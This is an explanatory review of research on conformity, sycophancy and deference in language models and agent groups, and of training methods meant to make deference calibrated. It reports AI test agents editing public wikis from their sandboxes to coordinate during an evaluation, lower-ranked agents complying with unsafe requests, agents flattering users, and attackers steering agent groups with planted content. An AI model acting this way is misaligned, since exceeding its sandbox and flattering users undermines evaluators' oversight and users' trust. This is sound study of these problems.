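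Models also conformed more when the task was harder, as they should according to social learning theory. A good copying rule would also depend on their confidence in the correct answer, but this had no consistent effect once Bellina and colleagues accounted for difficulty. Most models conformed more when their answers were public, which suggests that they were not using the other answers only as evidence. The models in the audience test described earlier did not show this effect, but they had been told that only accuracy counted.

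More recent models still conform when the group's answer is close to their own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found this in all the frontier models it tested, but they hardly conformed at all when the group's answer was far from theirs. Increasing the number of other participants from five to ten often made little difference. The paper suggests that a few agents could therefore move a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

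Agents can also create a false majority by hiding their disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a conversation privately opposed a position, but many went along with it in public. When asked privately how many others were opposed, they guessed 14 to 38 percentage points too low. Conformity fell by about 14 points on average when the researchers removed an instruction to fit in, but by only 3 when they removed a statement that the others seemed supportive. The agents were mostly responding to the conversation itself. As in an information cascade, public agreement hid private evidence.

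### Groups that settle on a position they would not normally choose

An agent's own preferences can pull against the majority. To find out which wins, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the opinion experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They added a term h for the model's bias towards one opinion:

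P = ½[1 + tanh(β(d + h))].

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses its favoured opinion 69% of the time. If everyone else holds the other opinion, it chooses the favoured one only 4% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% support for the favoured opinion. But if more than about 72% start with the other opinion, the group settles at about 94% support for that one, even though every member has the same bias as before.

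A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. Beyond it, the bias always wins in the end.

Whether groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents kept the majority's starting choice depended on the topic. They always moved to "renewable energy", even when nearly all agents started with "fossil fuels". They also consistently chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when agents started evenly split. But some groups stayed with "biological sex classification" when 70% of agents started with it, and almost all groups did when 90% started with it.

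De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. They then tested 20 pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of its agents holding the disfavoured opinion. For most pairs, the formula correctly predicted whether the group would keep that opinion or recover.

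Agents that join a group temporarily can also change its opinion permanently. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents that always support the disfavoured opinion would be enough to tip a group of 50. After they left, the group would stay at about 94% support for that opinion. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept its new position on gender and sex. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on the group's support for renewable energy. For some other pairs, fewer than five stubborn agents could tip a group of 50.

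The paper calls a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if its opinions started evenly split. That position may be neither harmful nor false, since the pairs include contested political questions and choices such as cats or dogs. The agents were also unusually limited, because they saw a list of opinions without arguments, could not remember their own earlier choice and answered with little or no reasoning. Agents that can discuss the evidence may be harder to push towards the opposite position.

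### When agents meet in pairs

Groups can also reach a surprising agreement when no agent sees what the whole group is doing. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words in each encounter. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, but the prompt didn't include the group's size.

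To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. The simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, and checks against real model outputs gave very similar results.

GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents agreed on "African" 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A few early chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories determines the result.

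Interaction could reverse a model's initial preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose "straight" more often than "gay" before any interaction, but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". This can happen because a model's first choice can favour one word while its responses to a mixed history favour the other. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss this. The group size at which the outcome became certain also varied, from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

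Larger groups found it harder to agree in the experiment where agents chose between "k" and "z", but in this game they became more predictable. The difference probably arises because each agent in this game considered only five past encounters, whatever the size of the group, while agents in the other experiment had to read a list that grew with the group. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values.

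### Deference to rank

The agents in these experiments were equals, but developers often give agents different roles. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether rank matters by assigning agents to 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or manager and employee. In one experiment, an agent tried to change its partner's mind. In another, it made an unsafe request that the partner should refuse. GPT-5 judged the results.

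The table shows how often the agent succeeded when it had the lower or the higher rank.

| Model | Persuasion, lower rank | Persuasion, higher rank | Unsafe request, lower rank | Unsafe request, higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
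| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Lower-ranked agents were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests in all six models, but the differences were only 2 to 6 percentage points. Deference may not explain all of the difference in persuasion. Both conditions began with the same kind of opening arguments, but an agent playing a manager may then argue more forcefully than one playing an employee.

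Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models are copying the dynamics of real conversations. Consistent with this, training models on human preferences made little difference to either effect. Telling GPT-5 not to show these effects nearly eliminated its compliance with unsafe requests. But the instruction also reduced persuasion to below 2% whichever agent had the higher rank, so GPT-5 probably became resistant to good arguments as well as to rank.

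Following a boss is different from copying someone prestigious, whose reputation at least reflects other people's judgement of their skill. A manager's title mainly shows who may give orders. It gives little reason to trust the manager's view on whether nuclear power is safe, and it doesn't make an unsafe request acceptable.

The experiments by Bellina and colleagues come closer to testing prestige. Models conformed more when the prompt described the other participants as scientists, police officers or judges, and less when it described them as children or chatbots. The most authoritative sources raised conformity by 15–20% on average. The models seem to have extended respect beyond the skill that earned it, since a judge has no special skill at matching colours. Fijian villagers did the same when they trusted a yam grower's advice about medicine. Shared group membership had an even larger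 effect in some models, with participants of the same stated nationality or group identity as the model raising conformity by up to about 60% compared with outsiders.

Such cues could be a particular problem when one agent decides for a whole group. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that combines its peers' views into a final decision. They varied how many of those peers were adversaries, how intelligent they were, and the length and style of their arguments.

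### The agents that used a public wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made most of about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. Nobody had set up the wikis for them or asked them to cooperate. Four independent researchers published the full record in September. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses that record to study how the agents influenced one another.

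Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a web browser. It had to answer a question using a number from a public statistics site, then answer variations of the question over five or six rounds, typically with waits of 10 to 90 minutes between rounds. Some agents discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside the sandbox. An agent in the fourth round could then post its questions and answers, which helped an agent still in the second.

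The agents remembered nothing after the test, so they could pass on information only through the pages they left behind. The wiki had no index, and 88% of its pages had no links leading to them. To find a page, an agent had to guess its name or look at the feed, a list of the latest edits.

The record contains the full text of each page after every edit, so De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct what was visible when an agent wrote something, but not what the agent had read. They analysed 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page about the test questions. Most usernames probably belonged to a single agent, although agents could change names and a few reused the same one.

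About a third of the agents created a new page for their first edit about a question, and the rest added to an existing page. When agents added to a page they had not edited before, 89% of the time that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed. A page that took up a fifth of those lines had about a one in five chance of being chosen. A page's current visibility mattered much more than how many agents had written on it before. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, those with ten lines in the feed were about eight times as likely to attract a new writer as those with one.

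The agents also chose usernames for the wiki, building them from pieces such as "Open", "Agent", "Research" and "Scout". They used only 256 different pieces in 1,201 names. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", a newcomer had about a 20% chance of using it too. Names on the page where an agent first wrote predicted its choice better than names in the feed, and older names had little influence.

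The third choice was how to word a message. De Marzo and colleagues compared 17 pairs of competing forms. Two pairs were terms that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round. The others were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", or habits of style, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed". Agents again copied each form nearly in proportion to how common it was. When one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses elsewhere, agents chose the page's form 72% of the time.

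Simple simulations based on these rules reproduced much of what happened. In one, agents created a page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 in the feed. Of the simulated pages, 8.4% attracted at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. A few pages became popular because each edit put a page back at the top of the feed, where more agents could find it.

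This is good evidence that copying could have produced these patterns, but it doesn't prove that it produced all of them. Agents working on the same question often arrived at about the same time and would have needed the same page, so that page would have filled the feed even without copying. Similarly, "OECD" became popular in usernames on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions. Copying is a more convincing explanation for forms such as "R4", which an agent would have been unlikely to invent independently.

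### Why early writers set the conventions

De Marzo and colleagues summarized the choice of wording with a simple rule. If m_A is the probability that an agent writes form A when only form B is visible, and m_B is the reverse, then

P(A) = m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B) × share of A.

The first two quantities represent the agents' own habits. Their sum, which is roughly how often agents ignore what is on the page, averaged 0.09 for coined terms, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits of style.

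Suppose that "R4" is form A, with m_A = 0.05 and m_B = 0.04, and that a page contains three uses of "R4" and one of "#4". The next agent will write "R4" with probability

0.05 + 0.91 × 0.75 ≈ 0.73.

The first writer on a page has a large influence because their choice makes up 100% of the uses the next writer sees there. Suppose the rule holds from the second use onwards, and compare two otherwise identical pages, one where the first writer uses "R4" and one where the first writer uses "#4". After ten uses, the expected share of "R4" is 84 percentage points higher on the page that started with "R4". After a hundred uses, it is still 68 points higher.

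For a habit of style, with m_A and m_B adding up to 0.28, the same difference is 57 points after ten uses and 30 after a hundred. Agents often write "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" without an example, so the page gradually drifts back to what they would have written anyway. They have no such habit for a newly coined term, so its use depends almost entirely on who wrote first and which pages the next agents happened to see.

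The same process explains why the wiki did not become uniform. Each page kept its own conventions because agents mostly copied the page they were writing on, while agents starting new pages copied whatever conventions were in the feed. Two uses of the same convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page. A simulation based on the rule gave a difference of 15 points.

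### Why the response curves differ

Agents on the wiki copied proportionally, but many agents in the opinion experiments were conformists. The table compares these two kinds of copying, using the values for "R4" above and a majority force of 2 with no bias.

| Share already using an option | Chance of choosing it on the wiki | Chance in the opinion experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
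| 75% | 73% | 88% |
| 90% | 87% | 96% |

Unlike a strongly conformist group, a group that follows the wiki rule has no tipping point. The expected share moves slowly towards m_A/(m_A + m_B), the level set by the agents' own habits. If those habits are weak, a page can drift far from this level by chance.

The settings may produce different curves because they direct the agents' attention differently. In the opinion experiment, an agent had only a complete list of opinions to consider, which made the majority easy to notice. An agent on the wiki was busy with a timed test. If it reused one example that it happened to see, its choices would match the shares on the page exactly.

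Individual agents could also be conformist even though the overall curve is proportional. Suppose each agent adopts a form once its share passes a threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. About 30% of agents would then adopt a form with a 30% share, even though none of them copies proportionally. Errors in estimating what agents had seen would usually flatten the curve as well. An experiment that randomly assigned different pages to the same agents could distinguish these explanations.

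### Cheap coordination and easy steering

Copying helped the wiki agents cooperate. It gave them shared terms that a newcomer could understand immediately, and it gathered them on a few pages where they could find help. Choosing "R4" over "#4" didn't affect the quality of that help as long as other agents understood the term. But OpenAI was presumably trying to measure what each agent could do alone, so the agents' successful coordination was a problem for the test.

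The same habit makes a group easy to steer. Someone can introduce a term or procedure by writing it where the next agents will look, without access to the models or their instructions. A message posted during a quiet period stays near the top of the feed until the next agents arrive. The wiki agents were especially easy to influence because none of them could remember an earlier convention.

A small intrusion by an attacker usually fades in a conformist group, but an intrusion that passes the tipping point can have effects that last after the attacker leaves. In a group that copies proportionally, even a small intrusion has some effect, which lasts longest where agents have no habits of their own.

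De Marzo and colleagues warn that outsiders could plant false answers as well as new terms. This is plausible, but they measured only where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their messages, not how often they copied a wrong answer. Unlike a name for a round, an answer can be checked against a statistics site, and agents that check will not copy answers in proportion to how common they are.

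The wiki rule gives a rough idea of how much checking would help. Suppose the first answer on a page is wrong, and agents who work out the answer themselves are right 90% of the time. If 30% of agents do this and the rest copy, about 41% of the first ten answers on the page will be right on average. If only 3% of agents work out the answer themselves, the average falls to about 5%.

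## Can a model be trained to defer only when it should?

Training can partly teach a model to defer only when it should. It is easy to make a language model defer less, but most methods also make it less willing to accept good corrections. Training on a balanced mix of good and bad advice has sometimes made models better at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, at least on questions with known answers. Researchers know much less about how to train a model to notice that a reliable source has become unreliable.

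### Less deference without better judgement

In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave in to users far less often than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also missed many more good corrections from credible sources.

This difference might only mean that Opus was surer of its first answers, so the researchers also changed the behaviour of individual models. They used prompts that warned against sycophancy and, in two open models, steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. Both methods reduced the influence of users and of credible sources together. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for the open ones.

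Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found the same problem when steering Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to hold its answers more firmly. After a user questioned its answers, the unsteered model abandoned 6.1% of its right answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. Strong steering reduced these figures to 0% and 1.5%. Lee then steered the model according to a classifier's prediction of whether its first answer was right, which raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised it by 6.9 points, so the classifier was not accurate enough to achieve most of the possible gain.

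### What a fair test measures

Suppose half of a model's first answers are right, and a user then argues for a wrong answer whenever the model is right and for the right answer whenever it is wrong. A model that always gives in and one that never does both end up with half their answers right. A fair test must therefore measure both how often a model abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones.

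Let a be the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Lee calculates the change in accuracy as

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below c/(c + k). Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. After the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With the same two rates, a model that started above 76% would have become less accurate.

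The model also needs enough tokens to reason. Qwen3-4B got these results with replies of up to 1,024 tokens. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to respond immediately, but abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could write a full reply. Lee tested only small models and a challenge that contained no argument, so the results may differ for larger models or for challenges that include one.

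Counting changed answers can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the count depends on both how far a claim moves a model and how confident the model was in its answer. Suppose a user's claim multiplies the odds of a wrong option by 10 in each of two models. If the first model gave the right answer a probability of 95%, it drops to 66% and keeps that answer, while a second model that started at 80% drops to 29% and switches. Both models gave the claim the same weight, but only the second would count as sycophantic. A fair test would therefore record probabilities and, where the source's reliability is known, compare the shift with the one Bayes' rule supports.

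### Making the user's opinion uninformative

An early remedy was to train models on examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A fictional professor agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true, and the model learned to judge the claims correctly.

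The larger models then rejected false sums almost every time, even when a user described as a mathematics professor endorsed them. The training data contained no arithmetic, so the effect generalized to a new topic. The effect was weaker on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, where models repeated the user's view at most 10% less often. The smallest model, however, began to agree with every false sum.

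The method depends on the model already being able to answer correctly on its own. Wei and colleagues removed claims that a model got wrong when it was not shown the professor's opinion, because a model that cannot tell whether a claim is true has no basis for treating the opinion as irrelevant. A model with 62 billion parameters was almost always right with this filter and behaved erratically without it. The model's own ability to judge claims served as the check that critical social learning requires.

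But a model that ignored users completely would also pass these tests. In the training data, the professor was right no more often than chance, so ignoring the professor was the best policy. Real users, and especially real experts, are usually right more often than that, so a model that ignored them too would throw away useful evidence.

### Training on good and bad advice together

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion. Two small models discussed trivia questions, producing several alternative replies at each turn to form a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned points if its answer was right and if it led to right answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of examples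 of resisting and accepting persuasion.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer on new trivia questions after each kind of training.

| Training | After bad persuasion | After good persuasion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist false claims almost eliminated its ability to accept corrections, and some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. Yet a test that measured only this resistance would have ranked this training first, because on a separate set of false claims these models adopted 15%, compared with 23% after balanced training and 61% without training.

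The balanced model seems to have learned to check proposed answers for plausibility. In the 8B version, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. Each speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This check can work even when a model could not have produced the right answer itself, as long as it rates that answer as more plausible than its own. It will fail if the model rates a false answer as more plausible than the true one.

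Later results are less encouraging. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models to keep a right answer when a user insisted on a wrong one, to correct a wrong answer when shown supporting evidence, or to do both. They tested each model on four datasets, for 16 combinations. Training models only to resist pressure made them yield less often in 12 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also made them worse at using evidence. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes from evidence also fell, by about 50 points.

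Training on both goals failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before training, yielded more often on all four datasets after it was trained to resist pressure. Balanced examples therefore help, but they do not always teach a model to defer only when it should.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to separate the two goals in the reward itself. For each question, they wrote two passages that supported opposite conclusions, and recorded the model's answer to each passage without any pressure. They then added a user who claimed authority and insisted on one conclusion. One part of the reward was

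1 − P(the new answer contradicts the earlier answer to the same passage).

The earlier answer depends on the passage, so a model cannot earn this reward by sticking to one conclusion regardless of the evidence. Other parts of the reward favoured following the passage and penalized vague or automatic agreement.

The training carried over to some forms of pressure it had not included. When users hinted at a wrong answer, five models followed the hint about 16 points less often, though they still did so 53–64% of the time. On *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of social sycophancy, emotional validation and indirect advice fell by 11–18 points. But models accepted the user's framing as often as before, and their moral sycophancy did not improve. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that avoiding these two failures requires a model to challenge a premise, while the training taught it to resist claims of authority.

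The method checks the model's answer under pressure against its own answer without pressure, so it also works on questions that have no answer key. This also means it rewards the model for keeping a wrong answer it gave before the pressure began.

### Penalizing agreement

Another approach leaves the training data alone and corrects the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making a model more likely to agree with mistaken users. It subtracts the following penalty from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief:

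λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here β is the strength of optimization, r is the reward, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among the original model's agreeing and correcting responses, respectively. Of all the policies that agree with the mistaken user no more often than the original model did, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

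In the earlier example with β = 2, agreement earned 1.0 and correction 0.5, and training raised agreement from 30% to 54%. The penalty for that example is 0.5, which cancels the advantage and brings agreement back to 30%. In the example with one rare, charming response among the agreeing ones, the penalty is 0.86, even though agreement earns less than correction on average.

The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but does not remove any the model already had. It also requires the developer to know which users are wrong. Suppose a user is right, the original model agrees 90% of the time, and the rewards are again 1.0 and 0.5. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 96%. If the developer applied the 0.86 penalty to everyone, agreement would instead fall to 81%, so the model would reject a true belief more often than it did before training.

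Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement with a belief, which is difficult when the only sign of it is which points the response mentions. Strong optimization may produce forms of agreement that the detector misses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a chatbot write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and kept the comment with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under the ordinary reward, but less under the adjusted one. They did not test whether the chatbot would still accept a good correction.

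### Training with sources of varied reliability

If models follow bad sources because they trained with good ones, an obvious remedy is to vary the sources, as DeepMind's team proposed for the sphere-following agent. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Epistemic Context Learning* that variety alone may not be enough. They trained small language models beside two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They showed the models how both peers had answered five earlier questions and rewarded correct final answers.

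Qwen 2.5 3B reached 86.5% accuracy on mathematics problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it reached after training without peers. One peer had always been right in training, so the model had little reason to learn to doubt both. It also made little use of the peers' track records, since its accuracy fell only to 81.1% when the researchers swapped the peers so that the one with the bad record was right.

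The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the earlier questions and answers, and earned a reward for naming the more reliable peer. It then received the new question along with its own summary of the peers. Accuracy on the same problems rose to 100%. Giving the reward for naming the reliable peer without splitting the task reduced accuracy to 75.7%, because the model learned to identify that peer from clues in the current answers instead of from the peers' earlier answers.

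The two-step method also helped larger models without further training. When three of four peers gave deliberately flawed answers, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on difficult science questions from 90% to as much as 100%, though the test had only 40 questions. But a model that relies on peers' records is vulnerable when those records stop predicting who is right. When the researchers reversed the peers' reliability, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%.

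Zhou and colleagues leave sources whose reliability changes to future work. Handling them requires separate training. Suppose a source is equally likely to be good, with 90% accuracy, or useless, with 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and it has just answered five questions correctly. If sources never change, this one is probably good, and its next answer has an 88% chance of being right. If sources have a 10% chance of switching between good and useless after each answer, that chance is only 81%. A model that is right 85% of the time on its own should follow the source in the first case but not in the second, even though the source's record is identical. The model can learn the difference only if its training shows how often sources change.

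A model can also learn to use peers better on average and still become easier to mislead. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained and tested models on separate collections of quiz questions, with peers whose past agreement with the model ranged from 0 to 100%. Reinforcement learning with peers present gave the best accuracy, but that accuracy was less stable under peer influence than the untrained models' accuracy. Models typically switched from right to wrong answers under peer influence more often than from wrong to right.

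A separate problem is that a claim can look well supported because one weak source repeats it. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repetition could override models' preference for credible sources, and that prompts did not sufficiently fix this. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility taught models to disregard repetition while still preferring credible sources, but the paper leaves open whether this carries over to more realistic tasks.

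### Keeping evidence independent in groups

In groups, the simplest remedy is to have agents answer privately before they talk. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found this necessary when they generated their training conversations, because a second model that could see the first one's answer generally adopted it, even when it would have answered differently alone.

Private answers preserve disagreement at the start, but discussion can still eliminate it. When Llama 3.1 70B discussed trivia questions with the weaker 8B model, the team did worse if the stronger model spoke first, because it was then the first to revise its answer after seeing the other's. The loss equalled 82% of the accuracy gap between the two models. Balanced training of the stronger model reduced this to 18%. On common-sense questions, which the training did not include, the effect of speaking order fell from 5.3 points to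 0.8. A group could also avoid the problem by counting the private answers before any discussion.

Private voting cannot remove errors that agents share because they were trained similarly. If five agents' errors are as correlated as those of the nine-model panel described earlier, their private votes are worth only about two independent votes.

Mixing models helps only if at least one member has knowledge the others lack. When Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the one strong peer in a group of four different models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gained little from the group. The researchers suspect this was because both models shared the strong peer's knowledge. Earlier experiments found that members of mixed teams quickly became more alike when they read one another's full answers, so the variety may also need protection.

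Limiting contact between learners is one way to preserve a variety of solutions. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd compared fully connected human groups, in which everyone could learn from everyone else, with groups of the same size in which only some members were connected. People in fully connected groups copied successful members and soon became alike. Partially connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and combined them into complex ones that fully connected groups never found.

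It is unclear whether this works for AI agents. In the formula-finding experiment described earlier, agents that read only one neighbour in a ring produced the least variety. Limiting whom they could read may not have given them enough time apart to develop different ideas. Forcing agents to search alone in some rounds widened the search in the bandit experiment, but did not make social learners reliably better than solo ones.

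### What can serve as a check?

A critical social learner needs a way to check what it learns from others, but a model that gives advice or makes a historical claim may never receive feedback on whether it was right.

One substitute is the model's own answer, produced before it sees what the source said. Comparing it with the model's later answer shows whether the source changed the model's answer, and the model can then check whether the source gave a reason. The reliability of this check depends on the first answer, but Lee's results suggest that models can use it better when they have room to reason.

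Another substitute is a source's record on questions whose answers are now known. A forecaster's past predictions, for instance, can help a model decide how much to trust the next one. The record should cover similar questions, and the model should give recent ones more weight if the source's reliability changes.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence of credibility. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from how similar it is to the other documents a model has retrieved, so it needs no labels. This will mislead the model if most of the documents repeat the same outdated claim.

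Agreement with the model itself, which Song and colleagues treated as a measure of trust, can be even less informative. If a model is right on only 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a perfect peer would agree with it 60% of the time, and a peer that guesses at random would agree 50% of the time. Telling the two peers apart with any confidence would take about a hundred questions.

Checking a model's answers for consistency can expose some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a developer could penalize a model in training for siding with whichever person in a quarrel tells the story, without deciding who was at fault. But a model that always blamed the older person would also be consistent, so this check cannot show that a verdict is right.

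A model also has to judge when checking is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. Each scenario required three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it or help it. The rules and costs were explicit, which made it possible to calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 57–82%.

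Most of the models bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped some useful tests.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, given the evidence so far. This corrected some errors but introduced new ones, so a better estimate of a source's reliability does not always lead to a better decision about whether to follow it.
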